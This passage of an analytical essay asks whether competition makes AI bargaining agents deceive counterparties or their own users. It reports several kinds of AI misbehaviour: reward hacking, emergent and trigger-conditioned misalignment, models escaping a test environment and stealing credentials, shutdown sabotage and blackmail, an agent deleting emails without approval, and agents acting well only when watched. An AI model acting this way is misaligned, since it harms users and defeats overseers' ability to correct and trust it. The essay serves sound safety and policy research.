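Firm limits on deception should also survive selection better than a general concern for the other side. Giving weight to the seller's payoff affects every offer the agent makes, while firm limits cost the user money only when deception would have been profitable. The experiments so far suggest that deception often earns little extra.

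The middle view leaves several hard cases open. A seller's agent that knows a bicycle has bad brakes and says nothing hasn't lied, but the buyer may get hurt. Most people would want the agent to speak up. They may disagree about whether it should mention a scratched frame, or a rival shop that sells the same bicycle for $20 less.

Another case arises when the counterparty is desperate or badly represented. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, it paid about $200,000 less on average than when it bought from a copy of itself. A buyer's agent could get a discount like that with honest offers alone. Few people would object if the seller were a large company that chose a cheap model, but many would if the seller were a widow selling her only house, even though the agent behaved the same way.

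The user's own wishes can settle some of these cases. Microsoft Research points out that pushing too hard for a convenient meeting time can damage a relationship with a senior executive. A buyer may likewise want to pay a neighbour a fair price, and a loyal agent would then be kind on the buyer's behalf and offer one. But an agent can do this only if it knows what its user wants. Someone who types "get me a good price" hasn't said how she wants it to treat a neighbour, a widow or a company, so the agent follows the developer's default.

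## Does selfishness for a principal turn into selfishness for the agent itself?

Someone who sends a ruthless agent to buy a bicycle expects it to stay loyal to him while being ruthless with the seller. Competition may well produce agents like this, because an agent that keeps part of the gain leaves less for its user, and people drop agents that earn them less. If so, the selection that makes agents selfish on their users' behalf also keeps them from pursuing their own gain.

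This works only if somebody can see what the agent takes. Training can also give a model habits that nobody selected for, and some experiments suggest that one kind of misconduct can lead to others.

### Why selection should punish self-dealing

The formula with three weights makes the argument precise. An agent gives weight s to its own payoff, p to the principal's and k to the counterparty's. Suppose that k is zero and the seller secretly offers the buyer's agent $10 to accept a higher price. The agent agrees if

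s × $10 > p × (buyer's loss)

so the most it will let the buyer lose is (s/p) × $10. If s is half of p, that is $5. If s is zero, the agent refuses any bribe that costs the buyer a cent. Unless its aims change how the other side behaves, an agent with a positive s can't earn its principal more than an equally skilled loyal one, and it earns him less whenever it takes such an offer.

Selection for the principal's gain should therefore push both s and k towards zero, because the buyer loses a dollar whether the agent keeps it or gives it to the seller.

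All of this assumes that whoever chooses between agents measures what the principal actually gained. Suppose loyal agents win 0.50 of the surplus for their users, while self-dealing agents win 0.47 for theirs and keep 0.03. The two kinds start with equal shares of the market, and each grows in proportion to its recorded payoff.

| What the record shows about self-dealing agents | Payoff on record | Their market share after 20 rounds |
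|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | 0.47 | 22% |
| None of the loss | 0.50 | 50% |
| None of the loss, and results that look 0.02 better than an honest agent's | 0.52 | 69% |

Their users really get 0.47 in every row. In general, self-dealing agents lose ground only if

r × L > b

where L is what they cost the principal, r is the fraction of that loss that the record shows, and b is what they add to the record by making their results look better than they are.

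The value of r depends on how the agent takes the money. If it reports paying $45 but $55 left the buyer's account, he can see the discrepancy on his bank statement. But if it takes a bribe to pay $70 for a bicycle it could have bought for $60, the statement shows an ordinary $70 purchase. Selection should therefore be good at removing agents that steal but bad at removing agents that take bribes.

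### Natural selection or breeding?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish, and his argument has two premises:

- Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armies will hand more decisions to the systems that perform best and weaken the safety measures that slow them down.
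- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that let altruism evolve in animals will mostly be missing between AIs and humans.

To show that selection applies to AI, he uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents clearly meet all three. One reason he gives for why AIs would lack altruism is that animals and people often help those who can help them back, and humans will have little to offer an AI far more capable than they are.

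Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a biologist's sense. An AI is selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A system that automates a job and leaves somebody unemployed often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts traits as selfish if they expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A perfectly loyal bargaining agent can be selfish in this sense. Because it wins good deals, more people adopt it and professional negotiators lose work, even though it has kept nothing from its users. Part of Hendrycks's conclusion could therefore be true even if no agent ever cheated its principal.

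In some of Hendrycks's examples, the agent is selfish on someone else's behalf. A company might tell its agent "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law," and whatever extra the agent then earns goes to the company. Other examples concern the agent's own position. Hendrycks points out that an agent can spread because it is useful, but also because it only appears useful, is hard to switch off, or gains influence over the people who use it.

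The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the process resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as much as wolves do, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing the ones that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He establishes that AI meets the minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, and then draws conclusions that follow only when nobody chooses which systems get copied.

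Breeding doesn't always produce gentle animals. People bred some fighting dogs to be vicious towards other animals, or towards anyone except their owner. A market might similarly want negotiating agents that are selfish on their users' behalf.

Hendrycks anticipated the reply in an appendix, where he argues that competition determines what people select for, so a company that breeds more competitive AI under pressure from its rivals is still carrying out natural selection. The argument is convincing for how agents treat outsiders. If one firm's agent profitably misleads suppliers, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. But the argument doesn't work for self-dealing, because no firm gets ahead of its rivals by keeping an agent that steals from it. Competition gives firms more reason to find and replace such an agent.

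Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition has made some technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But the passengers who choose an airline are also the ones who die in a crash, so the example suggests that markets will protect an agent's user, who chooses the agent. It doesn't suggest the same for the seller, who has no say in which agent the buyer brings.

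When humans choose the agents, Lewontin's conditions still hold, but whether selection produces selfishness depends on what the choosers want and what they can see. Hendrycks's argument is stronger where they can see little. He compares AI to people who behave well only when someone might catch them. Thousands of generations of punishment haven't removed aggression and deceit from humans, because people inclined to them often hold back until it is safe. Boudry and Friederich answer that this is close to circular, since an agent will hide selfish motives only if it already has some. They also say that the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers reacting. The charge of circularity is weaker if training can produce the first selfish motive by accident.

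Selection can also favour agents that are expensive to replace. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has years of supplier notes that no other agent can use. If switching would cost the firm $10,000, the agent can waste or divert nearly that much before replacing it would save the firm money, so the firm may knowingly keep it.

The argument from breeding fails if agents start copying themselves. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that AI systems competing for money and computing power without human control would probably evolve to protect themselves and dominate others. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry repeats that Darwinian selection produces selfish creatures in computers just as it does in nature. He is more sceptical of the popular argument that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, meaning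 that any intelligent agent will want to survive because survival helps with almost any goal.

That argument doesn't depend on selection or on a positive s. A loyal agent might resist being switched off in the middle of a deal because it couldn't haggle for the buyer afterwards. Its resistance would look like self-interest, but would cost the buyer money only if the agent's replacement were better. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These results show that models can act against the people in charge of them, but not whether they did so for their own sake or for the sake of a task.

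### When the score is not the gain

As long as a model's training score matches its principal's gain, its deals can't show which of the two it is pursuing. The difference appears only when the two diverge. Suppose a company rewards its agent for the percentage discount it gets off the asking price. One seller asks $80 for a bicycle and will settle for $70, a discount of 12.5%. Another asks $120 for an identical bicycle and will settle for $85, a discount of 29%. An agent pursuing its principal's gain buys at $70 and accepts the lower score, while an agent pursuing its score buys at $85. If every seller inflated the asking price by the same percentage, the company couldn't tell the two agents apart.

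Selection makes this worse, because the company will keep the agent that gets bigger discounts. The company would also see nothing wrong in its own records, which show excellent results.

Scoring agents by users' ratings is no safer. Hendrycks notes that when people try to reward an AI for being right, they actually reward it for saying what they believe is right. An agent that tells the buyer he got a bargain at $85 may get a higher rating than one that admits it missed the chance to buy the bicycle for $70.

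AI systems have exploited gaps of this kind for years. Hendrycks describes a program that played a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to go in circles, hitting the same three targets again and again. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored more than the programs that followed the course.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the aim as cheating on the evaluation. On that description, the models pursued a score at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI had set the test to find out how capable they were, and it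 would have learned less from a score they got by cheating.

Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract. An employer can't list every situation an employee will meet, and a developer can't write a reward that is right in every situation. They write that AI agents are optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." An employer can at least rely on the employee to share some sense of what the contract was for, while a developer has to hope that training has produced something similar.

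### An agent with another master

An agent can cost its user money even if it has no stake of its own. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that developers, and the companies that deploy agents, may steer the agents to serve the developers' or companies' interests. They treat this as a conflict of interest, like that of a lawyer who puts his own business ahead of his client's.

The brief's main example is Amazon. In April 2025 the company introduced "Buy for Me," an agent that buys from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined this with other features in "Alexa for Shopping," which recommends products based on data including a customer's shopping history and preferences. Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app, collect data on what they buy from competitors and recommend its advertisers' products. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent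 weighs its own products against the alternatives. The brief offers no evidence that the agent favours Amazon, but a customer would have trouble finding out whether it does.

We can add developers' interests to the formula as a fourth weight. If users did all the selecting and could see their losses, they would push this weight towards zero, as they would s. But the developer decides what to train for, and selection is strongest in training. The developer also has reasons to accept a disloyal agent that a user would reject.

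For example, suppose a travel agent books a hotel that costs the user $20 more than an equally good one, and the developer earns a $5 referral fee. The developer also expects $200 in future fees from this user, which it will lose if she finds out and leaves. Steering her to the dearer hotel is profitable if

$5 > (chance that she finds out and leaves) × $200

that is, if the chance is below 2.5%. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users often can't see which options an agent rejected or why. Each loss is also usually too small to be worth a lawsuit. They therefore doubt that disclosure would be enough, and they propose a legal duty of loyalty for developers and deployers.

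A rival developer could promise to take no referral fees, and users might prefer that developer. That would restore the pressure for loyalty if users could check the promise. If they couldn't, a developer that kept its promise would look the same to customers as one that broke it, and would earn $5 less per booking.

Some disloyalty doesn't raise the price a user pays. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not the client loses anything. Similarly, a company that runs a shopping agent could use what it learns from its customers' deals for its own business. Users who compare agents by the prices the agents get would not select against this.

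It makes little difference to the user whether the money goes to the agent or the developer. The distinction matters to anyone trying to prevent the problem, because a developer can remove a preference for its advertisers whenever it wants but may not know how to remove a motive that appeared by accident.

### Does misconduct spread?

Such a motive could appear if training an agent to deceive counterparties made it more deceptive in general. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar problem in plant breeding, where some potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The growers did not know how the potato's genes worked, and developers know little more about how a large model works internally. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded bargaining agents for profit alone, the agents also became more deceptive, but toward their counterparties.

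The best-known evidence that misconduct can spread comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained models such as GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, a spread that researchers call *emergent misalignment*. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. One suggested an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, their accuracy fell to 47.4%.

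In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly elsewhere. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed made the bad behavior less likely to spread. Anthropic has used this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, in training its commercial models.

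One explanation for why permission to cheat makes a model better behaved is that training shapes the character the model plays. An assistant that secretly writes dangerous code is probably a bad one, so training on examples of this pushes the model towards a bad character in general. An assistant that exploits a loophole after being told to could be decent, so those examples may not have the same effect.

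Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this technique and two others can hide the misconduct without removing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to answer in a template that looked like Python code.

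| Model | Share of training examples with insecure code | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with the code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would conclude that the models were nearly harmless. Some misconduct appeared with the template even when only 5% of the examples contained insecure code.

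A second dataset made the cue easier to see. It consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the user said he was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry," the rate was 4.3%.

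Further training didn't remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned to write insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models then passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a question contained cues from coding. With inoculation prompting, the instruction permitting misconduct became a cue for it, and so did harmless instructions with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Conditional misconduct was less common, but didn't disappear, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples with written-out reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses inoculation prompting.

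These results show that a model can learn to behave quite differently in different contexts. A negotiating agent might therefore learn to deceive counterparties and stay honest with its user. But if it learns to be dishonest whenever people discuss a price, and not only when it is talking to the other side, it will also deceive its user about prices, even if it is honest with him about other subjects. A user most needs the truth when he asks how the deal went, and that conversation is about offers, limits and prices.

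### Why negotiators might be different

None of these experiments involved negotiators. One especially important difference seems to be that, in almost all the examples of misconduct, the model harmed the person it was supposed to be helping. For example, it gave users insecure code or poisonous recipes. A model that cheats on a coding task also fails whoever set it. A negotiator that lies to a seller, however, is helping its user. This behaviour could fit a treacherous assistant, but it could also fit a devoted advocate with few scruples about outsiders.

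Another difference is whether the agent has permission to deceive. A buyer who tells his agent that bluffing is fine has given it something like an inoculation prompt. If the developer tells the model never to deceive anyone and then rewards it for deals won by lying, the model learns to break rules. The experiments on permission suggest that this would spread to other behavior more than permitted bluffing would. A strict rule against deception could therefore be worse than no rule if training rewards breaking it.

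The researchers also measured general misconduct, not self-dealing. Praising Nazis is alarming behaviour, but a model gains nothing by it, and it doesn't show that the model has started to pursue its own score or survival. Even an agent that disobeys its user may have nothing to gain. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted them without waiting, which harmed her and didn't benefit the agent.

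There is slight evidence that an agent can deceive outsiders without also deceiving its principal. The Claude model that cheated customers by avoiding refunds in the vending-machine simulation openly listed this among its successful strategies in its year-end review. But nobody designed the simulation to test whether the model was honest with its owner, and an agent has little reason to hide conduct that made its owner money.

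### The missing experiment

A direct test would train agents to exploit counterparties and then measure how they treat their own principals. None of the studies above does this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained suitable agents, but their judge scored only what the agents told the other side. Other researchers could build on their published code and 4,561 bargaining scenarios, of which their own experiments used ten.

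The experiment would need several versions of one model:

| Version | Reward in training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | How often the model deceives its principal anyway |
| Ruthless | The principal's profit | Whether training for profit changes this |
| Honest but tough | The same, minus a penalty for deceiving the counterparty | Whether deception causes the change, or hard bargaining |
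| Permitted to bluff | The principal's profit, with a prompt saying that both sides have agreed to bluffing | Whether permission limits the spread |
| Disloyal | A secret payment from the counterparty | Whether the tests can detect self-dealing at all |

After training, each version would bargain for a principal and then report to him. In some negotiations, the experimenters would arrange for the agent to make a costly mistake, such as rejecting an offer that was better than the final price. The principal would then ask whether he could have got a better deal, and an honest agent would tell him about the offer it rejected.

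Self-dealing is harder to test because the agent must have something to gain. Experimenters could tell the buyer's agent that its ratings decide whether its operator keeps it in service, then have the seller's agent offer it a five-star rating in exchange for an extra $10. In half the cases, they would instead tell it that ratings have no effect. An agent that accepts the offer only when ratings matter is probably acting for itself, while one that accepts in both cases may just be easy to persuade. The principal should also be making his last purchase, so that the agent can't be accepting the rating to help him in future deals.

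The experimenters would run each test both with the agent believing that its principal will read the transcript and with it believing that nobody will. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. An agent that is loyal only when its principal can see the transcript would have the same fault. The principal should also ask some questions unrelated to prices, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misconduct can depend on cues like the subject of a question.

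The experiment wouldn't need many conversations. If the untrained version misled its principal in 1% of reports and the ruthless one in 4%, about 215 reports from each would make the gap twice its standard error. But that would compare only two particular models, so the experimenters would also have to repeat the training several times, as Dubiński and colleagues did with three to six copies for each mixture of code and conversation.

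If the ruthless version deceived its principal more than the honest but tough one did, while earning him about the same amount, the habit of deception would be the likely cause. If both became more deceptive toward him, the pursuit of profit would be the more likely cause. If neither did, and the disloyal version was easy to catch, then selfishness for the principal would not have turned into selfishness for the agent, at least in that model.

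The experimenters could then add selection. They would start with a mixture of loyal and disloyal versions and, after each round, copy the half that had earned the most. One group of experimenters would go by the gains the agents reported, and another would look up what each principal could have got. If the argument for selection is right, self-dealing should die out in the second group. It might spread in the first.

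## Which rules would change the kind of agent that wins?

A rule can change which agents do well without changing what any agent cares about. If an agent can save its buyer $5 by inventing a rival offer, and the buyer faces no penalty, agents that invent offers will spread. If a court or marketplace fines the buyer $10 each time, they will die out. The rule has this effect only if somebody enforces it and the agent can't get the same $5 in a way the rule doesn't cover.

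### What lawyers may say

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, and most states have adopted some version of them. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer acting for a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to anyone else. An official comment exempts some statements that negotiators don't usually take at face value, including price estimates and claims about what settlement a party intends to accept.

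Suppose a lawyer is buying the bicycle for a client who would pay $100, and tells the seller "I cannot go above $60." The lawyer can probably say this, because the ABA's ethics committee considered a similar case in 2006, in which a plaintiff insists on $200 but would take $150, and treated it as ordinary bargaining. But in a 1993 opinion about lying to judges, the committee had said that the authority a client gives a lawyer to settle is a material fact. "My client has only authorised me to pay $60" may therefore be riskier than "we won't pay more than $60," even though a seller would take both to mean the same thing.

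The exemption doesn't cover an invented rival offer, and anyone who tells that lie can also be sued under ordinary law. In a 1952 Massachusetts case, a landlord falsely told a tenant that somebody else had offered a much higher rent, and the state's highest court allowed the tenant to sue. Another comment to Rule 4.1 treats misleading half-truths as misrepresentations, which would cover the example of the bicycle that sold for $50 without its wheels.

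If AI agents had to follow the lawyers' rule, they would lose most of the tactics that can leave a seller worse off than not selling. They could still bluff about their limits, so the market would reward agents that bluff well. The exemption for bluffing has the same weakness as Carr's comparison with poker, since an ordinary seller may not know that bluffing is allowed.

Enforcement would be the larger problem. A lawyer who lies for one client risks losing the licence she needs for all the others, so the penalty can be far greater than the gain. An AI agent has no licence, so the closest equivalent would be to suspend its provider from a marketplace. The provider would then lose every customer who trades there.

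Breaking the rule also becomes more profitable as more agents follow it. Suppose 30% of sellers really have another buyer. Honest sellers mention one only if they have one, while dishonest sellers always claim to. If a fraction h of sellers are honest, the chance that a claim is true is

0.3 / (0.3h + 1 − h)

When half of sellers are honest, a claim is true 46% of the time, so a sensible buyer's agent won't raise its offer much in response. When 90% are honest, 81% of claims are true, so buyers' agents will raise their offers more and the remaining liars will earn more per lie. A ban on lying therefore needs stronger enforcement as it succeeds, or the few agents that still lie will do very well.

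### Who answers for an agent's lie

The duty of loyalty in agency law requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, and forbids it from taking payments from the other side without the principal's consent. This pushes s, the agent's weight on itself, towards zero and keeps p, its weight on the principal, high. It doesn't change k, the weight on the counterparty. The duty would therefore protect users from agents that take bribes, but by itself it would not stop agents from being selfish by proxy.

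Companies already take different positions on how much they owe the user. The investment app M1 markets its AI adviser as a registered fiduciary, legally required to act in the customer's best interest, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We're Excited for in 2027*. Public (2026), another investment company, announced agents that trade on a customer's instructions, under terms that made the customer solely responsible for checking those instructions and deciding whether a strategy was suitable. If customers can't tell whose agents give better results, a company that accepts responsibility pays for its mistakes while its competitor leaves customers to cover the losses.

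The seller's protection comes from the law of misrepresentation. In American law, a seller who reasonably relied on a material lie can usually undo the deal. A principal can also be liable for lies that a human agent told while apparently acting for him, even if he knew nothing about them. A program is not a legal person, so lawyers can't apply these rules to it directly, but courts could reach much the same result by treating the program as the user's tool. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

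Liability could change which agents people want. Suppose an agent's lie saves the buyer $2, and one lie in 500 leads to a judgment of $1,500 against him. Each lie then costs him an average of $3 in judgments, so a buyer who knew this would choose an honest agent even if he cared nothing for the seller.

Hardly anyone will sue over a $20 loss on a bicycle, and most buyers won't know what their agents said. The provider is a better target. If its agents cost 100,000 sellers $20 each, the total is $2 million, which is enough to interest a regulator or class-action lawyers. The provider also has the transcripts and can retrain the model. Making it liable would put the penalty where selection is strongest. A provider that expects to pay for its agents' lies has a reason to stop rewarding lying in training.

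### What developers ask of their own models

Only developers' written rules already apply to nearly every deal their agents make. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to help both its users and society without deceiving anyone. Anthropic ranks being "broadly ethical," which includes honesty and avoiding harm, above helpfulness. The constitution also rules out white lies, so in one respect it is stricter than the rule for lawyers.

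| What the buyer's agent does | Under the lawyers' rule | Under Claude's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Offers $45 and keeps quiet about its limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Says "I cannot go above $60" when it can pay $100 | Usually allowed | Forbidden |
| Cites a $50 sale, omitting that the bicycle had no wheels | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Invents a rival offer | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rules also cover the agent on the other side, such as a seller's agent. The forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* includes lines saying that Claude should be courteous to agents it doesn't work for as long as they are courteous too, but that it need not follow their instructions.

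OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) discusses third parties as a danger to the user, for example when a website hides malicious instructions to the assistant. The assistant is supposed to respond by following the "chain of command," a ranking of whose instructions count. This protects a buyer whose agent meets a hostile seller, but it doesn't protect the seller when the buyer is hostile.

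OpenAI also says it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then have to judge morality "at a very broad level." The argument has some force in bargaining, where people disagree about how much a buyer owes a seller. But the seller has no say in the buyer's instructions, so leaving the question to users lets the side that gains decide it. OpenAI does commit to optimising its models' answers for the user's benefit instead of revenue, which addresses the conflict between developer and user.

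So far, models' conduct doesn't clearly reflect these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 lied at nearly the same rate in *PieArena*. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after publishing the constitution, had the lowest honesty score of the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested. The simulated setting might excuse this, because the models were playing buyers and sellers, and the constitution doesn't treat false statements as lies when they are part of role-play that a user has set up. The models may be more honest when a real person could lose money. Until somebody measures that, a seller has little reason to trust a Claude agent more because of what Anthropic has published.

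She would have more reason if the rule were absolute. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company generally prefers judgement to fixed rules because rules can work badly in unforeseen situations, but concedes that fixed rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test. Anthropic reserves them for especially high-stakes behaviour. Predictability is more valuable in bargaining than in most other work, because a promise of honesty changes the other side's offers only if they can rely on it. A model that usually tells the truth but makes exceptions at its own discretion gets less of that benefit.

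### Asking law firms about negotiating norms

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company wanted to understand how lawyers represent clients while still respecting fair outcomes. The report rests on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, so these are ideas under discussion and may never become rules.

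The user could sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) compares this to a power of attorney. Clubic notes that French law has regulated such mandates since 1804, and that a person acting under one cannot act outside its terms.

A signed mandate would help settle whether an agent had permission to make a deal. If a buyer's mandate stops at $100 and his agent agrees to $110, the seller could have checked the mandate first. But if she can read the limit, her agent will ask for exactly $100. To avoid this, the buyer could sign and seal the limit before the negotiation starts, and a marketplace would open it only if there was a dispute. The marketplace could then check whether a claim like "I cannot go above $60" was true, which is impossible when the limit exists only in a private prompt. The mandate could also have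 a public part, stating for example that the agent may not claim to have offers it doesn't have.

The same document could make agents tougher. A buyer who shows the seller a signed limit of $45 has made the kind of commitment Schelling described, provided he can't then sign a higher one. If both sides do this, more negotiations will fail. To get honesty without more failed negotiations, a marketplace could verify the public rules but refuse to display price limits.

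Anthropic is also reportedly considering how often an agent should consult its user. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting the user

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the buyer would rather pay $85 today than wait a week, and a wrong guess would cost him $15. Guessing costs him $3 on average, so if answering a question would take less than $3 worth of his time, the agent should ask.

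Asking the buyer a question can also affect how the agent treats the seller. If the agent asks, "May I tell her that you have another offer?", a buyer who has no other offer must choose whether to lie. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were far more honest when they had to spell out the cheating than when they could set a vague goal. But the agent's offers become less credible if the seller knows the agent can always go back and ask the buyer for more money.

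The third issue is how an agent can be suspicious enough of other agents without becoming "paranoid," as one of the newspaper's sources put it. An agent will overpay if it believes every claim, and miss good deals with honest sellers if it believes none. The right amount of trust can't be a fixed setting because, as in the example with rival buyers, it depends on how many sellers are honest. An agent would do better to trust a claim more when the seller's provider has a good record, but this requires someone to keep that record.

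### Licences, identities and records

According to Colliander, Anthropic's report on Project Swap compares AI agents with human brokers. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and financial advisers have to pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

A licensing exam would select for whatever it measured. If it tested only whether agents get good prices, it could make ruthless agents more common. If it failed agents for outright lies, they could switch to misleading truths, which the better-informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment already used more than lies. An exam therefore has to test for misleading impressions as well as lies.

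The test would also have to be long. An agent that lies in 1% of its negotiations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a lie, so examiners would need to see about 300 negotiations without a lie to be reasonably sure that the agent's rate is below 1%. An agent that lies at that rate and negotiates 5,000 deals a day would lie in about 50 of them.

The result would hold only for the model version and prompts tested. Examiners would have to include prompts that demand ruthlessness, and repeat the exam whenever the developer updated the model. A model might also behave well only because it detected that it was being tested. To make tests harder to detect, regulators could send test buyers and sellers into the live market, as they send mystery shoppers into shops.

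Records of conduct depend on knowing who is behind an agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to make verifying identity and enforcing contracts cheaper. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the technical standards that companies and researchers had proposed for trade between agents. One of them, the Agent Commerce Protocol, has four steps:

1. The agents negotiate and sign a record of what they agreed.
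2. The payment and the goods or work go into escrow, which means that neither side can take them yet.
3. An evaluator, which may itself be an AI agent, checks whether the work meets the terms.
4. The protocol releases the payment or returns it.

Escrow makes some lies unprofitable. If the seller's agent claims that the bicycle's brakes work and the evaluator finds that they don't, the buyer gets his money back. But inspecting the bicycle wouldn't reveal that the seller had invented another buyer. So escrow would favour agents that are honest about the goods, but it wouldn't penalise agents that lie about rival offers. Mao and colleagues also warn that an attacker could take over the evaluator.

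These standards were at very different stages in early 2026. Mao and colleagues considered the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, the most mature, and it was already in live use for payments. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for identifying agents and limiting what they can spend, was a draft with little deployment. ERC-8183, a newer draft, adds escrow and can connect to portable reputations. It was created partly because agents on one platform had reportedly done more than $3 million of business (an unaudited figure) with one another without escrow or verification. Agents could therefore pay strangers before they could reliably find out whether those strangers cheated.

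Whoever writes the winning standard will have a lot of power over the market. In July 2026, the French competition authority called for open standards for trade between agents, so that no dominant company could set the rules alone, according to Clubic. The authority also relayed companies' fears that agents negotiating prices would collude. Honesty rules wouldn't prevent collusion, because two agents can fix a price without lying to each other.

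### Replacing the haggle

A marketplace could also replace haggling with a central system that decides who gets what, based on what agents report about their users' preferences. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) calls allocation the missing layer in the standards for agent commerce. Agents can already find and pay one another, but the standards don't settle who should get a scarce good.

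Whether lying helps depends on how the system uses the reports. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are looking for jobs. Ana and Ben want the bank most, then the shop, then the warehouse. Cal wants the shop, then the bank, then the warehouse. The bank prefers Ana to the others, and the shop prefers Ben to Cal.

Under a system Boston once used to assign school places, each employer immediately fills its job from the people who ranked it first. The bank takes Ana and the shop takes Cal, so Ben is left with the warehouse. Ben would have got the shop if his agent had lied and ranked it first, so selection would favour agents that tell such lies.

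Under *deferred acceptance*, employers hold applicants only provisionally. The shop holds Cal at first. When the bank turns Ben down, Ben applies to the shop, which drops Cal in his favour. The bank turns Cal down too, so he goes to the warehouse. Ben gets the shop with an honest list. Economists have proved that no applicant can gain by lying under this system, so even an agent that would do anything for its user has no reason to submit a false list. Ruthless agents therefore have no advantage that would lead markets to select them.

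The outcome is also *stable*, meaning no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. This makes the system easier to enforce, because nobody can persuade a better partner to leave it for a private deal.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether language models behave as the theory predicts. They ran 21,000 trials in markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries, using agents that ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents, each representing an applicant, had to find partners among five agents on the other side. In some markets, the agents had up to 30 rounds to talk and agree on matches themselves. In others, each applicant's agent submitted one ranking to a central system.

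In every setting, deferred acceptance gave a stable outcome in at least 86% of trials. When the agents talked to randomly assigned partners, the best setting reached only 60%. Free negotiation gave stable outcomes more often when the applicants' agents could choose whom to approach. A few settings were then stable nearly every time, but most were below about 70%.

The agents also told the truth more often than people had in earlier experiments.

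| System | Honest rankings by AI agents | Honest rankings by people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| A version adjusted to give applicants better matches, where lying can sometimes pay | 87% | about 70% |
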